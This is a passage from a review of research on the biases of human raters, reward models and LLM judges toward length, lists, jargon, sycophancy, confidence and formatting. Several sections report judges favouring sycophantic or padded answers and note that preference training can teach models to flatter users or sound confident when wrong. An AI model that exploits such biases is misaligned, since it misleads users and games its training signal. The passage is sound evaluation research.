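| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
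| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The ratings only partly support Wu and Aji's conclusion that judges are more forgiving of factual errors than of brevity or bad grammar. Crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, by a margin equivalent to winning 58% of comparisons between the two. The other judges preferred the short correct answer, by margins equivalent to 69% for the experts, 79% for GPT-4 and 60% for Claude-1. When the long answer had several minor errors instead, both models and the crowd workers preferred it to the short one, while the experts rated the two about equally. The models were much harsher than people on bad grammar, and rated answers with bad grammar below even those with major factual errors.

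These models are now old, and the experts' ratings are based on few comparisons. GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer separately, so the answers differ in content as well as in their flaws. When asked how to deal with stress, it recommended a support system in the correct answer, and deep breaths and a hobby in the one with spelling mistakes. Wu and Aji also asked their judges to consider the level of detail, so a judge who favoured the longer answer was partly following instructions.

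In a second experiment, the judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer above the long one with several minor errors (1158 to 993), the reverse of its overall ranking. It had apparently noticed at least some of the errors but given them less weight than length or detail, which Cao and colleagues would call a problem of prioritization. Crowd workers gave short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy rating (963 and 955), so they seem to have missed the errors altogether, which would be a problem of perception.

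### Five rewritten properties

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to compare models' judgments with people's. It tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. For each prompt, GPT-4o produced an altered answer with more of the property and a matching answer without it. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, judged the pairs, as did three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice was taken as the human preference.

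Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the altered answer, and miscalibration is the share in which a model disagrees with the human majority. Reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average across the five properties, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

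A high skew doesn't by itself mean that a model differs from people. Structure had the highest skew of these but the lowest miscalibration, at 12.6%, because people also liked lists. On sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models picked the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs because they picked it in different pairs. The model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

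A miscalibration of 40% is high, but some of it is probably noise, since three votes don't always settle which answer people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues also count a pair against the altered answer if it has no human majority. People could answer "tie", while a reward model's scores are almost never equal, so this definition may exaggerate the difference between people and the model.

The rewrites changed more than one property. In an example about exercise, the longer answer also specifies "at least 30 minutes daily" and mentions cortisol, so it has more information and jargon than the original. These extra changes make it hard to attribute a preference to length alone. They matter less when comparing people with models, because both saw the same pairs.

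Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to find where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, people tended slightly to prefer the answer with less of a property (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models tended to prefer the one with more (+0.36). The researchers suggest that training amplified small imbalances in the data. The evidence is indirect, since they didn't train models on balanced data to see whether the preferences disappeared.

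The researchers tried to correct the models with further training. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the property, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner over the altered answer. They also mixed in some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

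Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models hadn't originally chosen structured or sycophantic answers more often than people did. In every new pair, the answer with the property is the rejected one, so the models learn that the property is bad rather than irrelevant. Developers should therefore check that a model overvalues a property before training against it.

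### Padding and completeness

A judge that prefers a longer answer may be rewarding padding or completeness. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for each separately. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts, typically from about 64 words to 178. The padding score is the judge's concordance score for length on these pairs, so a positive score means the judge tended to choose the longer text. In another 25 pairs, a program cut a full answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer text was more complete.

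| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, detailed prompt | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to choose the padded answer, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. When the longer answer was the more complete one, all five nearly always chose it. A judge that always chose the longer text would get 100% on this part of the test, so we can learn little from it about Llama and the Gemini models. The result is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which favoured extra length when it completed the answer but not when it was padding.

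With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a padding score can be as large as 0.28, so Claude's −0.12 is not good evidence that it prefers short answers. Soumik also found that 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the originals. He scored these pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer text.

The detailed prompt told the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, and the verdicts from both orders were combined. Both negative scores became positive with this prompt, possibly because the criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning. A padding score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. These results date from April to June 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

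Soumik tested formatting by presenting the same content in Markdown and plain prose, showing each pair in both orders. Scores for preferring Markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose Markdown 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Preferences differed greatly between topics. Claude always chose Markdown for maths and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing.

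### Is a preference for information a bias?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects win rates mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is measured by conditional entropy, which is how hard the text is to predict given the instruction, and it generally grows with length. Repeating an answer makes it longer but adds no information mass, since the second copy is entirely predictable.

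They tested the two parts by prompting GPT-4 to write in different ways and having it compare the results with its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, so extra length alone did not help. Answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details also usually lost, although their information mass was similar to that of the ordinary answers. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones, which matches the order of their information mass.

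These results are evidence against a simple preference for length, but they don't establish the formula, which Hu and colleagues introduce as an assumption. Asking for detail may also produce better examples or clearer explanations. Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information, because an invented date can be as hard to predict as a correct one. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70% on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, but this result can't show how much of the gain came from information.

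Hu and colleagues also propose AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They used it to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raised win rates for three sizes of Tulu 2 on both tests, but by less on AdapAlpaca, so part of the gain on AlpacaEval came with longer answers. Matching lengths removes the advantage of padding, but also that of a longer answer that tells the reader more. If information is a mediator, AdapAlpaca leaves out part of the real effect of length. AlpacaEval's own correction for length and Arena's correction for style involve a similar choice about which effects to remove.

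Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are worse. A judge who prefers a longer answer because it contains correct and relevant information isn't biased in this sense. Preferring it is a fault if the user asked for one sentence or if the information is wrong.

Evidence of the second fault comes from models that judge answers about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, even though the same model correctly replied that the name couldn't be determined when asked the question directly.

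Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then measured how much less often a judge agreed with people when people had chosen the less informative answer. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, the difference was 59 percentage points for GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o agreed with people 66% of the time overall, this implies that it agreed with them about 85% of the time when they chose the more informative answer and about 26% of the time when they chose the less informative one.

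When Zou and colleagues made the two answers equal in length, the difference fell to 45 points for GPT-4o and from 41 to 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matching lengths removed only a small part of the preference. The measure assumes that people chose correctly and that they chose a less informative answer because it was more accurate, which won't be true in every pair.

They had more success when the judge first used the image to correct the candidate answers, then compared each candidate with the corrected version. This reduced the preference for informative answers by up to 17% and improved agreement with people by up to 9.8%.

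## Which properties do people reward?

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed OpenAI's data on human choices between summaries. It found that what people liked varied with the kind of text, but that they more consistently disliked summaries that were too short, strayed from the subject or invented facts.

### Choices between summaries

The main sample had 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. A program measured each summary's length, how much of the post it covered, and how many new or complex words it used. GPT-4 assessed whether the summary was fluent and clear, and whether it matched the post's style and purpose, such as asking for advice. GPT-4 also counted invented and off-topic facts. Each result became a label, such as "fluent" or "in the longest quarter".

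Hu and colleagues then counted wins between labels. When people preferred one summary to another, each of its labels scored a win over each of the other summary's labels. The count excluded any label that both summaries had. For example, if a long, clear summary beat a short one with an invented fact, "long" and "clear" each beat both "short" and "invented fact". A Bradley–Terry model then used these wins to estimate a strength for each label. Under this model, the chance that one label beats another is the first label's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

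| Strongest labels | Strength | Weakest labels | Strength |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Same purpose as the post | 0.074 | Many invented facts | 0.007 |
| Clear | 0.059 | Many off-topic facts | 0.010 |
| Same style as the post | 0.050 | Two off-topic facts | 0.013 |
| Fluent | 0.043 | Very little of the post covered | 0.013 |
| Much of the post covered | 0.040 | In the shortest quarter | 0.014 |

Having no invented facts ranked only seventh (0.038), although having many ranked last. The longest quarter of summaries had a strength of 0.034 and the second-longest quarter 0.032. The longest quarter therefore beats the shortest 71% of the time but the second-longest only 51% of the time, so extra length helped short summaries much more than long ones.

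These strengths are closer to concordance scores than to regression coefficients, because the method doesn't hold the other properties fixed. In the example, it counted a win for "long" over "invented fact" even if the voters cared only about the invention. Hu and colleagues found that short summaries also tended to leave out much of the post, so part of the apparent dislike of short summaries is probably a dislike of missing content. The method may also partly explain why matching the post's purpose ranks first. It counts that label only when one summary matches and the other doesn't, and a summary that gets the purpose wrong probably has other faults.

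GPT-4's labels were fairly accurate. In a check of 50 summaries, it correctly split 43 into facts. It was right 89% of the time about invented facts and 83% of the time about whether a fact was on topic.

The team also built 1,254 pairs of news summaries from separate quality ratings. People tended to prefer longer summaries that covered more of the article. Off-topic facts made little difference, because the summaries rarely contained any. New words didn't rank among the strongest or weakest labels, whereas Oh and colleagues found that people mildly disfavored them in Reddit summaries.

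### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please people by agreeing with them. Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression to HH-RLHF and found that, with the other features held fixed, answers that matched the user's beliefs and preferences were more likely to win. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, though truthfulness and agreement conflict when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed, and the other corrected the user and explained why. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers without internet access then judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude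 2 had rated more likely to be true.

The crowd workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment shows how often a well-written falsehood can persuade an outside reader, not how much people like being told that they are right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined whether people prefer validating answers in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the pressure to agree depends on the validity of the claim, the user's openness, the subject and how the votes were collected.

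If users are usually right, voters who care only about truth will also seem to reward agreement, just as the judge in the first section's example seemed to favour length while choosing by accuracy. Sharma and colleagues' regression held truthfulness fixed, which should have separated the two effects, but its truthfulness labels came from GPT-4. If many of those labels were wrong, the regression may have attributed some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled rewrites, people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time, which also gives little support for a general taste for flattery.

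### Confident answers and missed errors

People's judgements of accuracy can be unreliable too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their reports of errors. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency.

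This can mislead an analyst who uses human labels to measure accuracy. Suppose an assertive answer and a tentative one each contain three errors, but annotators notice only one in the assertive answer and all three in the tentative one. The analyst records the assertive answer as more accurate and, if people prefer it, credits accuracy, although they may have preferred its tone. Accuracy then gets credit that belongs to assertiveness, whereas the random labelling errors in the earlier example shifted credit from accuracy to length.

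Findeis and colleagues, who used Gemini's labels, also found a mild preference for confident statements in all three of their collections. Neither result shows that people want false confidence, since confident answers are often right and readers who can't check the facts may reasonably treat confidence as evidence. But a model could learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on preferences may increase assertiveness disproportionately.

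### Why the effect of length varies

In HH-RLHF, length seems to matter very little. Oprea and Bâra reported in April 2026 that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. But the examples they print include the whole conversation. If their character counts do too, the shared text doesn't change the 16-character difference but makes it a smaller percentage of the total. For instance, if the shared text averaged 700 characters, the answers alone would average 256 and 240, a gap of 7% instead of 2%.

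In most of these pairs, the two answers had nearly the same length, which gave voters little chance to show a preference for longer ones. If each extra word adds 0.002 to a voter's log-odds of choosing the longer answer, that answer wins 50.5% of the time when the difference is 10 words, 55% when it is 100 words and 69% when it is 400 words.

The task also matters, because it affects what extra words contribute. A longer news summary can report more of the story, but a Reddit post may have only one main point, and more words add little once the summary has made it. In the Arena data, voters leaned towards verbose songs but towards concise professional emails.

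Oprea and Bâra also found almost no correlation between being chosen and positive sentiment (0.017) or the number of polite expressions (−0.007). Findeis and colleagues found a preference for politeness in MultiPref and PRISM, but they had a model judge the whole answer, which can be courteous without containing "please" or "thank you". Oprea and Bâra's refusal measure flagged 72% to 73% of both chosen and rejected texts. These rates seem too high to include only real refusals, so their similarity is weak evidence against the strong dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena.

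Sentence length may matter even when total length doesn't. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which models had written them. Forty pairs matched GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and the other 20 matched DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The students tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. The correlation between the difference in average sentence length and their preference was −0.59 over all pairs and −0.55 in the GPT pairs.

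A correlation of −0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in preference between pairs. It may somewhat overstate the strength of the relationship, because the researchers examined several surface features and this one had the strongest correlation. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, so readers may have liked short sentences or something else about GPT-5's style.

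The DeepSeek pairs can't settle this because the two models wrote sentences of almost the same length. Readers of these pairs may have cared just as much about sentence length but had little chance to show it. R1's stories averaged 95 words longer than V3's, but total length didn't predict which story readers preferred in these pairs.

### Differences between people

Any two of the seven readers chose the same story 51.9% of the time on average, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But one reader picked the story by GPT-5 or R1, the two reasoning models, in 80% of the 60 pairs, which would almost never happen by guessing. Another picked it in only 37%, and the average over all seven was 55%.

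The readers also judged each pair on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. A separate regression for each reader estimated how these judgements related to their overall choice. Two readers relied more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave positive weight to nearly all the qualities. These estimates are rough because each regression fits five coefficients to only 60 pairs, and a reader who already has a favourite may rate it higher on everything. Still, readers clearly don't always reward a quality they notice. They found R1's story more emotionally provoking in 61% of judgements but preferred it overall in only 43%.

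When tastes differ, an average coefficient can be close to zero even though nobody is indifferent, as in the earlier example of two equal groups whose length coefficients of 0.85 and −0.85 cancelled out. A developer who saw only the average might lengthen every answer, expecting no one to mind, and make the model worse for half its users.

Finding such groups takes many votes from each person. If someone who doesn't care about length compares 25 pairs, chance alone gives their estimated length coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.4. Among a hundred such people, some would seem to strongly prefer long answers and others short ones. With 225 pairs each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.13.

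Chance is a serious problem for the most striking result about individual users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each personal ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry strengths. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

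Part of this divergence is probably noise. When 25 votes are spread over as many as 20 models, each model can average only 2.5 comparisons. If a model normally wins 60% of the time and a user compares it only twice, it has a 16% chance of losing both comparisons and ending up near the bottom of that user's ranking. The two methods also gave very different correlations for the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but with so few votes it may also be more sensitive to chance.

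They then tried to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. Compared with using an average ranking, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry strengths. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real, although they tested on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction model. The differences may also concern topics more than taste, since two users who want the same properties could rank models differently if one asks about history and the other about code.

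A stronger test is whether knowing a person's past choices helps to predict new ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried this on PRISM and Community Alignment. They gave each answer a score for each user u:

scoreᵤ = e · V(w + dᵤ)

Here e is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, and V contains a few ways of scoring it. The weights w are the same for everyone, and dᵤ is how user u's weights differ from w. If every dᵤ is zero, the whole population shares one scoring rule.

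On Community Alignment, accuracy on new pairs was about 67%, and removing the personal terms changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal terms brought no reliable gain on PRISM either. For 60 new users, personal terms learned from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and those learned from up to 50 pairs were never more accurate than the shared rule.

The method did find personal preferences when Eldagla and colleagues planted them. They created 60 artificial users who often had opposite preferences. A single shared rule predicted 52% of these users' choices, while personal rules predicted 91%. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found strong preferences of this kind, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that e doesn't represent well.

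This conflicts less with the 115 personal rankings than it seems to, because rankings can differ by chance, and chance differences don't help predict new votes. It also fits how little Movva and colleagues gained from adjusting their predictions to each annotator's taste for paragraphs or lists.

Preferences might differ by age, gender or country, but many datasets can't show whether they do. OpenAI's summary data doesn't include the voters' demographics. Hu and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, 75% of its labellers were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. PRISM and Community Alignment are broader. PRISM includes about 1,500 people from 75 countries, and Community Alignment includes 15,000 people from five.

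If people in one country strongly rewarded a property that people in another disliked, the difference would affect each person's votes, so Eldagla and colleagues' personal terms should have captured some of it. But the study used only the English part of Community Alignment, which leaves out many possible contrasts. Pooling each group's votes could also reveal a difference too weak to detect in one person's votes.

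### Preferred plans and helpful plans

People may also prefer a text that helps them less. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. Participants said which plan they thought would help more, then followed one of the two, assigned at random. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

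A participant could follow only one plan for each question, because after that they would know the answer. The researchers therefore had to allow for differences in skill between the people who followed each plan. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which models the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(s − b)))

where s is the person's skill, b is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and g is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar formula covers the time taken. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower b is the more helpful.

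The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, counting ties as half. With about 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is around 8 percentage points, so neither figure is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. However, each plan had only about seven recorded attempts, and errors in measuring helpfulness would push both figures towards 50%.

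A more direct comparison avoids some of that uncertainty. The program assigned plans at random, so some participants got the plan they had just chosen and others got the one they had rejected. Accuracy and speed were mostly similar either way, so people were not simply choosing plans that suited them personally.

Balepur and colleagues then used regressions to test which surface features were associated with preference and which with helpfulness. The table shows the direction of each statistically clear relationship.

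| Feature of the plan | Preferred, maths | Helped, maths | Preferred, trivia | Helped, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | fewer | – | fewer | fewer |
| Words per step | fewer | – | fewer | fewer |
| Words shared with the question | – | – | more | – |
| Variety of words | less | – | – | – |
| Ease of reading | – | – | – | lower |

The features accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in preference. They accounted for about 5% of the variation in helpfulness for trivia and none for maths. People were right to prefer shorter trivia plans. They also preferred short maths plans with repetitive wording, but these features did not help people solve the problem. People preferred shorter plans but longer news summaries, perhaps because a reader has to carry out every step of a plan.

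Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked for a notable work by the film-maker Andrew Stanton. Most people preferred the plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over the one that told them to find his "major films". But everyone who followed the "major films" plan answered correctly, compared with 67% of those who followed the other. The phrase "biggest box office hit" looked harmless in the plan, but five people searched for those exact words and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which didn't help.

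Choosing the factually correct plan would not have solved the problem either. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by a GPT-4o agent, to use the 25 least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly.

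## Do language models reward the same properties as people?

Researchers can compare a language model's preferences with people's by asking it to choose between two texts. What a model changes when asked to write a better summary can also hint at its priorities. In *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) use PROFILE to make the fullest comparison of people with models as both judges and writers. They conclude that models share people's priorities fairly closely when judging texts, but not when writing them.

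### How PROFILE compares people and models

PROFILE extends to models the kind of analysis that Hu and colleagues applied to people in DecipherPref. It has 13 factors:

- in all three tasks: length, number of facts, fluency, coherence, the share of off-topic facts and the share of facts that don't match the source
- in summaries only: whether the summary has the same intent as the original post, whether it is equally formal, how many of the post's facts it covers and the share of its words that are new
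- in answers only: whether the answer addresses the core question (called receptiveness), the share of facts that add helpful information and the share that may mislead

A program counts the words, a trained scorer called UniEval rates fluency and coherence, and GPT-4o labels the rest. In a check of 50 summaries, GPT-4o's labels were correct for 86% on intent and 92% on formality. But Oh and colleagues print the same prompt for intent as for off-topic facts, a question about whether a statement relates to the main focus of the post. This is probably a copying mistake, though it leaves some doubt about what GPT-4o was checking when it labelled intent, which ranked as people's top priority in summaries.

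The human choices come from three existing collections: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, replies to questions in a Reddit forum for academics, and answers that use documents to explain something in simple terms. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 chose between the same texts that people had compared. The models also wrote texts of their own, with each prompt asking for five that would earn scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Oh and colleagues treat the text with the higher target score as the one the model prefers, so each prompt gives ten pairs.

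They then ranked the factors by concordance score for people and for each model, and used a Kendall correlation to measure factor-level alignment between each model's ranking and the human one. Ten factors form 45 pairs. The alignment is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, with the difference divided by 45.

### Writing and judging summaries

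The table shows the concordance scores for summaries.

| Factor | People | GPT-4o as writer | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same intent as the post | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Same formality as the post | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Number of facts | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Coverage of the post | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Coherence | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Off-topic facts | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
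| Facts that don't match the post | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Fluency | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| New words | −0.17 | 0.51 | −0.21 |

As a judge, GPT-4o ranked 41 of the 45 pairs of factors in the same order as people, an alignment of 0.82. As a writer, it matched people on only 26 pairs, an alignment of 0.16. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest alignment as a writer, at 0.29. All eight models ranked length first as writers in all three tasks, even though the summarization prompt described a good summary as "a shorter piece of text".

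In one example, GPT-4o summarized a post by a Reddit user who owed $500 for gas at an old college house. Its summary with a target score of 5 has 93 words and mentions that the user is new to Reddit and has moved back to a Midwest hometown. People preferred its summary with a target score of 3, which has 61 words, leaves out both details and covers slightly more of the post.

GPT-4o both labelled formality and judged the summaries, which might have raised its formality score as a judge. But Llama 3.1 70B scored almost as high, at 0.72, with the same labels, so this is probably not the main reason for GPT-4o's high score.

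The difference between writing and judging is smaller in the other two tasks, and for some models it reverses.

| Factor-level alignment with people | GPT-4o as writer | GPT-4o as judge | Mixtral as writer | Mixtral as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Replies to academics | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Answers from documents | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.20 |

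The writers' alignment is clearly higher in the other tasks than for summaries, although Oh and colleagues describe it as similarly low. One reason is that people ranked length higher in those tasks. For answers from documents, they ranked it second, after receptiveness, so a writer that puts length first is closer to their ranking.

Mixtral's −0.20 is weak evidence of which properties it rewards most. Its factor scores as a judge of these answers all lie between −0.04 and 0.06, so tiny differences determine the order of the factors. Mixtral agreed with people on only 53% of the pairs.

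Oh and colleagues also applied the method to 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges. Correctness scored a perfect 1.00 for both, while length scored −0.05 for GPT-4o and −0.10 for Gemini. So a model that prefers longer summaries won't necessarily prefer a longer solution when it can see that the solution is wrong.

### How reliable is the gap?

If a model ranked ten factors at random, its alignment with people would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The models that wrote summaries have alignments from −0.16 to 0.29, so none is clearly different from chance. GPT-4o's alignment as a judge is 0.82, more than three standard deviations above zero. Alignments probably vary more by chance than this calculation suggests, because length, number of facts and coverage rise together, so they tend to move up or down a ranking as a group.

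The way ties are counted may account for part of the gap. In the preprint, Oh and colleagues include pairs that tie on a factor when they score a model as a writer, but leave them out of the other scores. This matters most for factors with few possible values, such as intent, which either matches or doesn't. Suppose two of a writer's summaries differ on intent in 24 of 100 pairs, and the one with the higher target score matches the post in 19 of those 24. Counting the ties gives a score of (19 − 5)/100, or 0.14, which is GPT-4o's score as a writer. Dropping them gives 14/24, or 0.58, close to the human score of 0.60. The rule for ties could therefore explain why intent seems so much less important when models write.

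The treatment of ties can't explain the results for length or new words. Summaries seldom tie on length, and GPT-4o's length score of 0.98 is already close to the maximum. Dropping ties never changes the sign of a score, so GPT-4o would still use more new words in its higher-scoring summaries, while people tended to choose summaries with fewer. These two differences are the strongest evidence that the properties models favor when writing differ from those people prefer.

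A judge also has an advantage over a writer because it sees the same pairs of texts as people do. Correlations between factors in those pairs shift the judge's scores and people's scores in the same direction, so some of the similarity between their rankings comes from the pairs themselves rather than from shared priorities. Writers produce their own texts, in which the factors may be correlated differently.

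When a model judges text, high agreement with people also limits how far its scores can differ from theirs. This limit doesn't apply when a model writes text. GPT-4o agreed with people on 78% of the summaries. Ignoring ties, its score for a factor that differs in nearly every pair, such as length, could differ from the human score by at most about 0.43.

### Is a target score a preference?

Oh and colleagues assume that a model prefers the text it writes for a score of 5 to the one it writes for a score of 3. To check this, they calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 and Mixtral assigned to each of their own summaries of 100 posts, and it rose with the target score (correlations of 0.98 and 0.82). They also had three models write texts without a target score, and in every task these were most similar to the texts written for a score of 5. For GPT-4o's summaries, the similarity rose from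 0.79 for a target of 1 to 0.90 for a target of 5, but for Tulu's it rose only from 0.83 to 0.86.

The set-up may still exaggerate the importance of length. The model writes all five texts in response to one prompt, starting with the worst, so it can easily make each text look better than the last by keeping the content and adding to it. In a printed example about a couple with scabies, GPT-4o adds the couple's ages at a score of 3 and a doctor's diagnosis at 5. A model that wrote each summary in a separate conversation might rely less on adding detail. A model may also treat "bad" as an instruction to leave things out, in which case its bad summaries don't show what it dislikes.

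The models that wrote the summaries look better in a small test with people. Three crowd workers compared pairs of summaries by the same model, 90 pairs for each model. Depending on the model, a majority of the workers chose the summary with the higher target score in 57% to 76% of pairs, with 72% for GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o's higher-scoring summary is nearly always the longer one, the workers must also have chosen the longer summary in roughly 72% of its pairs. In OpenAI's collection, people's length score of 0.26 corresponds to choosing the longer summary in only 63% of pairs.

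Oh and colleagues take this to mean that overall choices can hide a mismatch on particular factors, and they warn that training on these choices could make models even wordier. Alternatively, people may have wanted more than the shortest summaries gave them. In one example, the lowest-scoring summary says only that a man told his girlfriend he wanted an open relationship, she got mad and he wants advice. People preferred even that summary to a longer one, but the researchers had picked the example to show a disagreement. With 90 pairs for each model, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which is too large to establish that people liked length more here than in OpenAI's collection. The test does show that a model with low factor-level alignment when writing summaries can still predict reasonably well which of them people will prefer.

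### Equal agreement and different priorities

Mixtral agreed with people on 52.6% of the summaries and had an alignment of 0.24. The Tulu 2.5 model from the first section's example agreed on 51.6% and had an alignment of 0.51. Another Tulu model, trained with a larger reward model, agreed on 52.0% and had an alignment of 0.64.

More than half of the difference in alignment between Mixtral and the first Tulu model comes from off-topic facts, the factor that had Mixtral's highest score (0.14) but that people ranked only seventh. Recalculating without it raises Mixtral's alignment to 0.39 and lowers Tulu's slightly to 0.50. Both models' scores for the other factors lie between −0.08 and 0.12, so their rankings again depend on small differences. With 1,000 pairs and no ties, the standard error of each score would be about 0.03.

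These low scores could also mean that the judges often returned ties. The human data contain no ties, so a judge's tie never matches the human choice, and each one pulls the judge's factor scores towards zero. Factor-level alignment doesn't reflect this effect because it depends only on the order of the scores. A judge with scores of 0.06 and 0.03 for two factors has the same alignment as one with scores of 0.60 and 0.30.

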